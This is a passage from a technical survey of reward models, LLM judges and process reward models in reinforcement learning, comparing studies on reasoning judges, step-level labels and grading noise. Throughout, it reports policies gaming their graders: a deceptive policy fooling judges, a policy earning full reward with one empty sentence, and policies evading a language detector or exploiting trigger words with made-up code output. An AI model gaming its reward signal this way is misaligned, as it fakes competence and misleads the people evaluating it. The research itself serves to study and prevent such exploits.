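To test the effect of reasoning length, Liu, Yu and colleagues set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium and high reasoning effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each setting.

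| Reasoning effort | Average length | Agreement | Effect on the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better reference scores, especially for Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Highest reference scores on average |

Making the reasoning 4.6 times longer added 6.1 points of agreement, and a further 4.9-fold increase added 3.4 points. The gains in agreement were shrinking, but the additional reasoning still made a clear difference in training. Policies reached high training rewards faster with the low-effort judge than with the medium-effort one, which suggests that the low-effort judge's errors were easier to find.

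Differences in training data and the reference judge's use of high effort complicate this result. The researchers kept only the low- and medium-effort examples whose verdicts matched the high-effort verdict, which left about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and 165,000 for the medium-effort one. More importantly, the reference judge also used high effort when it graded the policies, so the high-effort judge was trained to imitate the same process that later decided which policies were best. Its advantage may come from thinking for longer, from resembling the reference judge more closely, or from both.

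"Stronger" also means only that the reference judge gave higher scores. The deceptive Llama policy was trained with a judge that had itself been trained on high-effort reasoning, so longer reasoning did not protect the judge from manipulation. It may have led the policy to methods that fooled more judges.

### Two studies with opposite winners

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

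| | Liu, Yu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Judge's verdict | Score from 0 to 9, or a comparison in one experiment | Comparison of two stories |
| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation from the reference judge, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts alone |
| Training of policies | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
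| Reference judge | Reasoning model from a different family | Answer-only model from the same family |
| Judges that trained the higher-rated policies | Reasoning | Answer-only, in seven of eight comparisons |

The pairwise format of Raychev and colleagues' judges is unlikely to explain the conflict, because reasoning judges also did better in the Meta and Yale experiment with pairwise judges. The use of stories is also an unlikely explanation. Raychev and colleagues cite earlier work in which written reasoning reduced accuracy on creative writing, but their own trained reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only ones on the fixed test.

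Training length is harder to rule out. In the Meta and Yale study, the steep rise under reasoning judges took at least 700 steps to begin, while the main short-story runs ended around step 460. The steps aren't equivalent because the algorithms and batch sizes differ. Longer training might have let the short-story policies find a similar exploit, but some of those trained with reasoning judges were already getting worse.

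How the reasoning judges were trained explains part of the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs only on verdicts, with no written reasoning to imitate, and policies in the Meta and Yale study also exploited judges trained this way. Both studies therefore suggest that a reasoning judge trained only on verdicts can be a poor source of reward.

Raychev and colleagues could not copy their reference judge's reasoning, because that judge gives a verdict without writing any. Instead, they tried distilling a 4-billion-parameter judge from the reasoning of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This raised the small judge's accuracy on the fixed test from 60.0% to only 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%, so they used GRPO for the main experiments. If the Meta and Yale results carry over to fiction, GRPO may have produced a judge that is more accurate on the test but less useful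 in training.

This doesn't explain why the answer-only judges did badly in one study and well in the other. In each study, the judges that did best gave their verdicts in the same format as the reference judge. If judges with the same format share more of their errors, the concern about shared biases in the short-story study may apply to both studies, but neither tested this. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their reference and answer-only judges fall back on the same preferences from their Qwen3 base models when they see unfamiliar stories.

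Sharing a format can't be enough, though. The GRPO-only judges in the Meta and Yale study reasoned in text, like their reference judge, but they still trained policies that the reference judge scored poorly. The second answer-only model that compared the short stories also didn't clearly favour the answer-only side.

Another result from the short-story study suggests that training judges on the reference judge's verdicts affects which type works better. With untrained 4-billion-parameter judges, the reasoning judge produced the policy with the higher peak Elo rating (542, against 476 for the answer-only judge). After both types had trained on the verdicts, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak (961 against 803). The reversal may have occurred because supervised training made the answer-only judge a closer copy of the reference judge, or because it produced a better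 source of reward than GRPO did.

Testing these explanations would require training both types of judge on the same verdicts, then having several reference judges grade the same policies. If the preferred policy changed with the reference judge's format, shared errors would be a more convincing explanation. If one policy won under every reference judge, the differences in training would be a more likely cause. Even then, the experiments with Arena-Hard-V2 show that agreement between two language models doesn't prove quality.

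### Does a short critique help?

No study closely replicates either ranking. The closest other comparison is in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). They trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics and judges that had no special training. The judges wrote a short critique before the verdict, gave only the verdict, or gave the verdict and then explained it. GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge from the Meta and Yale study, graded the policies.

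Across 16 combinations of policy, judge and test, critique-first judges trained a better policy than verdict-only judges in seven, a worse one in eight, and an equally good one in the other. Most of the differences were small. Judges that explained their verdict afterwards gave the best result in 12 of the 16 combinations. Because the explanation came after the verdict, it can't have influenced it, so any real advantage over verdict-only judges must come from the change in the instructions. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict, which would explain why critique-first judges often did worse.

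These results are compatible with the Meta and Yale study's finding that long reasoning helps. A short critique from an untrained judge is closer to the 43-token reasoning that failed in that study than to the 982-token reasoning that raised reference scores. Also, one of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned before its verdict in all three formats.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

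*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support for training a judge's reasoning. It compares two reasoning judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on later tests, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

The judges' explanations differed much more than their verdicts. A judge might correctly prefer a compassionate answer, but only because it contained bullet points. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts could learn to add bullet points rather than show compassion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 40%.

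Lai and colleagues then trained one group of judges with a reward for every correct verdict. They rewarded a second group only when the verdict was correct and another model confirmed that the explanation matched the reference explanation. Training on verdicts alone raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. With the explanation check, accuracy reached 76.3% and the rate of wrong reasons fell to 29.2%.

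The judges trained with this check also produced better policies. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy averaged 53.9 over eight benchmarks before training. It reached 59.4 with the 14-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts alone and 61.7 with the one whose explanations were checked. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7, respectively.

Some of these benchmarks have exact answers, so the comparison doesn't depend entirely on grading by a language model. The table shows the policy's average score on four of them, which cover mathematics, science and code.

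| Training judge | Trained on verdicts alone | Explanations also checked |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| 14B | 61.9 | 63.4 |

Before any of this training, the policy averaged 64.2 on the same four tests. Checking the explanations limited the damage to these skills but did not improve them. The overall gains came from open-ended benchmarks, including Arena-Hard-V2, where a policy can score highly by misleading the judge.

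*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, also reports that training judges on verdicts alone made their reasons less consistent with human reasons, and that rewarding this consistency reversed the decline. Policies trained with the improved judges gained 7% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2. The deceptive Llama policy scored 89.6% on the same part of the benchmark, so the gain is weak evidence of better writing unless someone also reads the outputs.

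Neither Liu, Yu and colleagues nor Raychev and colleagues asked people to rate the trained policies' answers. Lai and colleagues checked their explanation grader against human annotators, but that doesn't show whether people preferred the resulting policies. Even a small blind test could have exposed the worst failure in these experiments, because people who ask for an essay can easily recognize a refusal.

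## Are rewards for each step worth their cost?

A reward for the final answer treats the whole solution as one unit. For example, a policy solving 3(x − 2) + 4 = 19 might make its only mistake in the third of five steps. If three of the eight rollouts in its group are correct, GRPO gives every word in this solution an advantage of −0.77, including the words in the two correct steps before the mistake.

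A process reward model scores each step separately. In the table, each correct step earns +1 and the first error earns −1. The last column adds up the rewards from each step onwards, as in DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO, but without the normalisation.

| Step | Advantage from the final answer | Step reward | Sum from this step onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3x − 6 + 4 = 19 | −0.77 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. 3x − 2 = 19 | −0.77 | +1 | 0 |
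| 3. 3x = 17 (should be 21) | −0.77 | −1 | −1 |
| 4. x = 17 ÷ 3 | −0.77 | none | 0 |
| 5. The answer is 17/3 | −0.77 | none | 0 |

Steps 4 and 5 get no reward because it is unclear how to score them. Dividing by 3 is the right next move, but it is applied to an incorrect line. Work on step rewards therefore focuses on finding the first error.

Training on final answers can eventually separate good steps from bad ones, because correct opening steps also appear in successful rollouts, and training on those rollouts makes them more likely. This gets harder as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of models that carry out long tasks, notes that a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step.

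A solution can also reach the right final answer despite a faulty step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions from open models of the time. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad-level problems. Rewarding the final answer would reinforce these faulty steps.

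### What a step label costs

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong final answer but that their current reward model scored highly, since these revealed the model's mistakes. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

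Lightman and colleagues then used their reward models to pick the best of 100 solutions to recent science and mathematics exam questions. The process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that changed only the type of label. The researchers didn't train a policy with either reward model.

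*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with computation. A language model completes the solution several times from the end of each step. The step's hard label is "correct" if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and its soft label is the fraction of completions that do.

With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. Each completion only has to write the remaining steps, which number nine after step 1 and none after step 10. Together they contain 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 0) = 360 steps, or as much text as 36 full solutions, whereas checking the final answer against a key takes one comparison.

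OmegaPRM needs fewer completions because it uses binary search to find the first error, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains. Testing the middle step shows which half to search next, so four tests are enough to find one step among ten. That takes 32 completions instead of 80. Either way, developers generate the labels once, and a conventional process reward model can then score new rollouts with little compute.

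### Why estimated labels are noisy

Completions show whether a solution can still reach the right answer, which isn't the same as whether its latest step is correct. If the model repairs a particular mistake in 10% of its completions, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight succeeds and the mistake gets a hard label of "correct". On a very difficult problem, a correct step might also lead to the right answer only 10% of the time, and its hard label would then be "wrong" 43% of the time.

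Adding completions reduces one error but increases the other. With 32, the risk of rejecting that correct step falls to 3%, but the risk of accepting the mistake rises to 97%. *Math-Shepherd* shows a similar pattern on 160 steps that its developers labelled by hand, where the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step and less accurate with more.

A more sensitive rule compares the success rate before and after a step. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the later rate by the earlier one and counts the step as wrong if the ratio is below 0.8. If a step cuts the success rate from 60% to 15%, the ratio is 0.25, so the step counts as wrong, whereas with a hard label it would probably be counted as correct.

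### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests verifiers on 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The verifier has to name the first wrong step or say that there isn't one. Three experts had to agree on each label, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts couldn't agree. The score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions (a) with accuracy on sound ones (b):

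F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

On the hardest problems, a reward model trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions and passed 86.1% of error-free ones. This gave it an F1 of 44.3, compared with zero for a verifier that passes every solution.

The public process reward models of 2024 did poorly at finding errors. The best of them averaged 42.1, and its score fell from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on the hardest set. The PRM800K model averaged 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to do the same task, scored 87.9.

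*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of labels using 7-billion-parameter reward models. Each model also had to choose the best of eight solutions on seven mathematics and science tests.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
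| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels were best for finding errors despite being the fewest, but the ranking reverses for choosing solutions. Best-of-n counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning is faulty, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for missing faulty steps. The best-of-n differences are small, though, and majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all three reward models.

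Combining the two automatic sources of labels reduced the amount of training data needed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the examples where the judge's label for the first error matched the one estimated from completions, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on these examples did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released models, which used this filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

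Human labels remain valuable in newer work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on automatically generated labels, and concludes that step annotations are particularly important for this test. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but exact checking doesn't guarantee a correct label. In one example, the mathematics was sound, but the step was labeled incorrect because its Lean translation named a theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept.

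*LeanPRM* also uses a stricter standard than ProcessBench. It marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. Across three training snapshots, the number of solutions where the verifier flagged a step before the official first error rose from 158 to 379. The developers suspect that some of these flags reflect the stricter standard instead of poor judgement, but they haven't tested this.

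### Verifiers that reason about each step

Reasoning verifiers need far fewer step labels than conventional process reward models. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 written checks, which covered about 8,000 steps. They kept only checks whose verdicts matched the human label at every step. Their 14-billion-parameter verifier, ThinkPRM, beat a conventional process reward model built on the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels.

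Without this fine-tuning, the reasoning models were unreliable step verifiers. They sometimes repeated themselves endlessly or tried to solve the problem from scratch, and small changes to the wording of the instructions could shift their F1 by 3 to 4 points. Even a small number of step labels helped. When Khalifa and colleagues ignored those labels and selected checks by the final verdict alone, they got almost twice as much training data but a much worse verifier.

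Zhao and colleagues trained verifiers that write an analysis of each step and a short program to test it. A 7-billion-parameter version without analysis or code scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 75.2 for the full version. The table shows how the full version scales with size and with the number of checks.

| Verifier size | One check per step | Average of eight checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
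| 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 | +6.1 |
| 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 | +5.3 |
| 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 | +5.0 |

Eight checks by the 7-billion-parameter verifier score higher than one check by the 32-billion-parameter verifier, but they use more compute. If all checks are equally long and compute is proportional to parameters, the eight checks use 56 units and the single check 32. Among the smaller verifiers, increasing size is clearly a better use of compute than adding checks. One check by the 7-billion-parameter verifier uses 7 units and scores 75.2, while eight by the smallest verifier use 12 units and score only 63.4.

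ThinkPRM also improved with more computation, whether it averaged several checks or reviewed its first one. The two approaches worked about equally well for the same number of tokens. But after calling a step wrong, the verifier became more likely to reject the steps that followed, so one mistake could lead to others within a check. Neither study trained policies with its verifiers, so these results measure the verifiers' accuracy and usefulness for selecting solutions, but not whether a policy trained with them could learn to exploit them.

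### High rewards for wrong solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Process reward models supplied all of the reward, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, the policy's average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Qwen, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to stop after writing one sentence that promised to solve the problem step by step.

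The second failure came from how the step scores were combined. If four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90, the overall score is 0.30 using the minimum, 0.23 using the product, 0.76 using the mean and 0.90 using only the last step. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum for the Qwen model, so a response consisting of one harmless sentence could earn a perfect score. Requiring a final answer would have prevented this exploit. Adding up step scores can instead favour longer solutions.

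With the Skywork model, much of the undeserved reward came from style. Training raised the policy's average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may also have been undeserved, because the policy still solved almost none of its training problems.

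Fixed tests had shown few signs of trouble before training. Rewording ordinary solutions rarely changed either model's scores by more than 0.1, so both seemed insensitive to style. In a separate attack, the researchers searched for text that would raise the Qwen model's scores, with little success, yet that model failed completely in training.

The policy was small and could solve very few of these problems, so there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. A stronger policy, or a reward that also used the answer key, might have done better. But training has also failed on easier problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an experiment by Agrawal in which a process reward model graded whole solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%.

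### Do step rewards train better models?

*Math-Shepherd* made an early comparison on mathematics by training two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, using either a process reward model or a reward model that scored the whole solution. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy and test | Before PPO | Whole-solution reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, grade-school problems | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
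| Llama 2, competition problems | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral, grade-school problems | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral, competition problems | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards improved results by 0.8 to 2.4 points, measured against an answer key rather than by a reference judge. However, the competing reward came from another learned model, not from the answer key, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to label the steps. For a ten-step solution, the text generated for labelling could instead have supplied 36 more rollouts. The results therefore don't show that step rewards are better at equal compute.

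DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. Both objections apply to process reward models, which also need labels for each step.

A more cautious approach keeps the reward for the final answer and uses step scores only to decide which rollouts to train on. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this while balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts. Averaging the step scores worked better than taking their minimum or sum. The average is less sensitive than the minimum to one badly scored step, and unlike the sum, it doesn't favour long solutions.

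Step rewards can help more in agent tasks, where a model may take many actions before it succeeds or fails, but their labels are also harder to obtain. Estimating the value of one action requires returning the website or software to its earlier state and finishing the task from there several times. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this method unreliable in general and infeasible for complex, long tasks.

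Language models can label the steps instead, but their accuracy depends on the type of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model labelled the steps of agents that search for information, and its labels agreed with the researchers' own 84% of the time. A second check used a stronger model and measured agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of that check, but an answer key helps least with them. People had to correct 46 of 450 step labels in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which covers the narrower task of writing software tests that expose bugs.

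Other methods avoid collecting labels in advance. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) judges each action during training by what happens next. It cites another 2026 system, RLAnything, as large-scale evidence that step rewards are essential for long agent tasks. *AttnSR* (2026) estimates which steps contributed to the final response by tracing the policy's attention, without a separate grader. Attention is the set of internal weights that show which earlier text the model draws on. The final result then determines whether those steps are rewarded or penalised.

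On ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks, this method improved results at every checkpoint and needed 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. It requires no extra rollouts, which take the largest share of the computation when labels are estimated. But total computation may not fall, because tracing attention also takes computation.

### How often to check

Checking every step may be unnecessary. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a search that writes several partial solutions, keeps those that a process reward model scores highest, and branches from them. The paper varies the number of steps between these checks.

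For example, a search might keep four partial solutions, branch each into four, and continue for 12 steps. If it checks after every step, it writes 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 steps and scores 192 partial solutions. If it checks after every third step, it extends each of the four solutions by two steps without branching, then writes four alternatives for the third step. Over four rounds, it writes 4 × (2 + 4) × 4 = 96 steps and scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 partial solutions.

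The best spacing between checks depended on the model writing the solutions. A strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached about 88% on the MATH-500 test with a check after every third step. With a check after every step, it needed roughly four times the compute to reach 87.5%. A weaker 3-billion-parameter general model did best on the same test with a check after every step. Waiting three steps between checks wastes much more work when a model makes more errors. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes three steps without an error 73% of the time, but one that gets each step right 50% of the time does so only 12.5% of the time.

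Frequent checks also worked better with small compute budgets, but checking less often became more competitive as budgets grew. With a large budget, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every second step was more accurate than a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checked every step. These experiments changed only how models searched for answers. Checking less often during training would also save computation, but each reward would then cover several steps, so correct steps would again share the penalty for a nearby error.

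## Which grading errors can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate many grading errors if they occur at random, but a few that the policy can trigger at will may ruin it. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the policy found a flaw in its grader and learned to exploit it repeatedly by writing one harmless sentence. Many grading errors can't be exploited this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because its answer key says 1/3.

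### Random errors

Suppose a grader rejects a correct answer with probability p and accepts a wrong one with probability x, whatever the answer looks like. If the policy is correct with probability q, its correct answers contribute q(1 − p) to the expected reward and its wrong answers contribute (1 − q)x. The sum is

expected reward = x + (1 − p − x)q

If a grader rejects a fraction p of correct answers and accepts a fraction x of wrong ones, and each accepted answer receives a reward of 1, a policy that is correct with probability q receives x + (1 − p − x)q on average. With p = 0.2 and x = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.7q, so improving from 30% to 50% correct raises the average reward from 0.31 to 0.45, a gain of 0.14 instead of 0.20. The constant 0.1 has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The factor 1 − p − x, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J, is 0.7 here, which weakens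 the signal but leaves its direction unchanged. If p + x = 1, correct and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, so the reward carries no information about correctness. If p + x is greater than 1, wrong answers receive more than correct ones on average.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the two types of error can have different effects at the same J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by this standard deviation. The table applies this result to large groups.

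| Share of correct answers | No errors | 30% of correct answers rejected | 30% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 3.81 | 1.48 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.48 | 3.81 |

False positives do the most harm on hard problems. In the first row, 85% of the answers that the lenient grader accepts are wrong. False negatives do the most harm on easy problems, because a large share of the answers rejected there are correct.

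Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its final result, as long as J is positive. They tested this on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy that solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows the policy's accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy |
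|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

Training was slower at lower J, stalled when J was zero and reversed when J was slightly negative. The runs were too short to show whether training with the noisy graders would eventually have matched training with the exact one. In the theory, adding a KL penalty makes learning stop short of perfect accuracy, at a point that depends on J, so grading errors can then lower final accuracy as well as slow training.

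### How much noise is too much?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on short programming tasks. They reversed every test result in a group of 16 rollouts with a set probability. Reversing the results flips the sign of every advantage in that group. With 20% of groups reversed, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength (0.8 − 0.2).

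With exact grading, the policy at its best passed an average of 90.0% of tests on new problems. That score fell by 0.4 percentage points with 20% of groups reversed, 2.1 points with 30%, 8.3 points with 40% and 30 points with 50%. With 50% reversed, the test results carried no information, but the policy still improved from 48.7% before training to 59.9%. Plesner and colleagues had left the penalty for a missing code block intact, so the policy could still learn the format.

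Errors at the same rate lowered scores more when they affected rollouts separately than when they affected whole groups. At a 10% error rate, reversing the grades of whole groups lowered the score by 0.9 points, reversing those of single rollouts lowered it by 3.6, and reversing single test results lowered it by 4.6. Separate errors can place a bad rollout above a good one in the same group, and normalising the rewards doesn't undo that. These differences come from only two runs for each type of separate error, and all the scores come from the same 90 problems.

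Tolerance also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen2.5 policy reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama policy collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Can more computation make up for a worse grader?

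Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. They tried every combination of p and x from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points, each with 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem, and measured accuracy against the exact answer key. Doubling the rollouts added about 3.4 points to the larger policy's accuracy, but the gap between policies trained with good and bad graders remained.

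In a further test with p equal to x, the larger policy did better with 64 rollouts and 30% errors than with four rollouts and no errors. More rollouts can therefore make up for a lot of noise, although a developer with an exact grader could also use 64. The remaining gap doesn't refute Rad and colleagues, because these runs used a KL penalty and made only one pass through the data.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives hurt more than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found at J = 0.3. Their evidence for this is weak. For the larger policy, they fitted this formula:

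change in accuracy = 0.565x + 0.577p − 0.936x² − 1.978xp − 1.052p²

This formula is very close to 0.57(p + x) − (p + x)², so it depends almost entirely on the sum of the two error rates, as J does. It predicts that accepting 30% of wrong answers raises accuracy by 8.5 points over an exact grader, and that rejecting 30% of correct answers raises it by 7.8. With one run per setting, the 0.7-point difference is too small to rank the two errors, and the predicted benefit of noise may be a flaw in the fitted curve. For the smaller policy, the paper's formula gives the opposite ranking, with a loss of 6.1 points from accepting 30% of wrong answers and 2.1 from rejecting 30% of correct ones.

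Problem difficulty could explain some of this disagreement, but none of these studies varied it to test this. False positives did more harm to the policies that solved fewer problems, as we would expect from the table of advantages. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of error rates, but their method can't show which type of error is more harmful either. They applied each type of error to a whole group at once, so swapping the two rates doesn't change the distribution of advantages.

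### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows p and x can remove the bias from the average reward:

corrected reward = (reward − x) ÷ (1 − p − x)

With p = 0.2 and x = 0.1, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, so correct answers average a reward of exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation. It also rescales every reward identically, which GRPO's normalisation would cancel, so developers have to correct the signal after normalising.

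Cai and colleagues developed a correction of this type and a second one that needs only p. They estimate p during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rules rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that the second correction raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a checker altered to reject certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the error rates before correcting the gradient. Its largest gain on mathematics with real reward models was 6.7 points.

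These corrections assume that all correct answers are equally likely to be rejected, and all wrong answers equally likely to be accepted. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, and the second correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

### Errors that the policy can repeat

A systematic error depends on what the answer contains, so a policy can learn to cause it or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an exact checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two policies, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo3 (7 billion). Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the original, error-free checker.

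| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

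The policies learned to avoid the false negatives. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Correct answers then earned a reward again.

False positives rewarded wrong answers, so training pushed the policies toward answers that the checkers wrongly accepted. By about step 50, the checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all rollouts then earned the same reward, and learning stopped.

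The two trigger words had very different effects because the policy used them differently. It could write "Certainly!" and then do the calculation properly. But to use "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the exact checker.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference as the trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that an exact checker would give to outputs containing the trigger. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so each correct rollout has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If a trigger word appears in one correct rollout and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = −0.33. In their experiments with many three-token triggers, common triggers led to collapse when their conditional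 advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

A lower error rate could even make the policies less accurate. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the policies ended up less accurate than with the wider range, especially OLMo. This was probably because the checker now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate every sum. Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

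Not every systematic error is exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied software tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

### Seven flawed graders and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward of a rollout exactly, which nobody can do for most tasks. The task involves access rules that allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features settle each decision.

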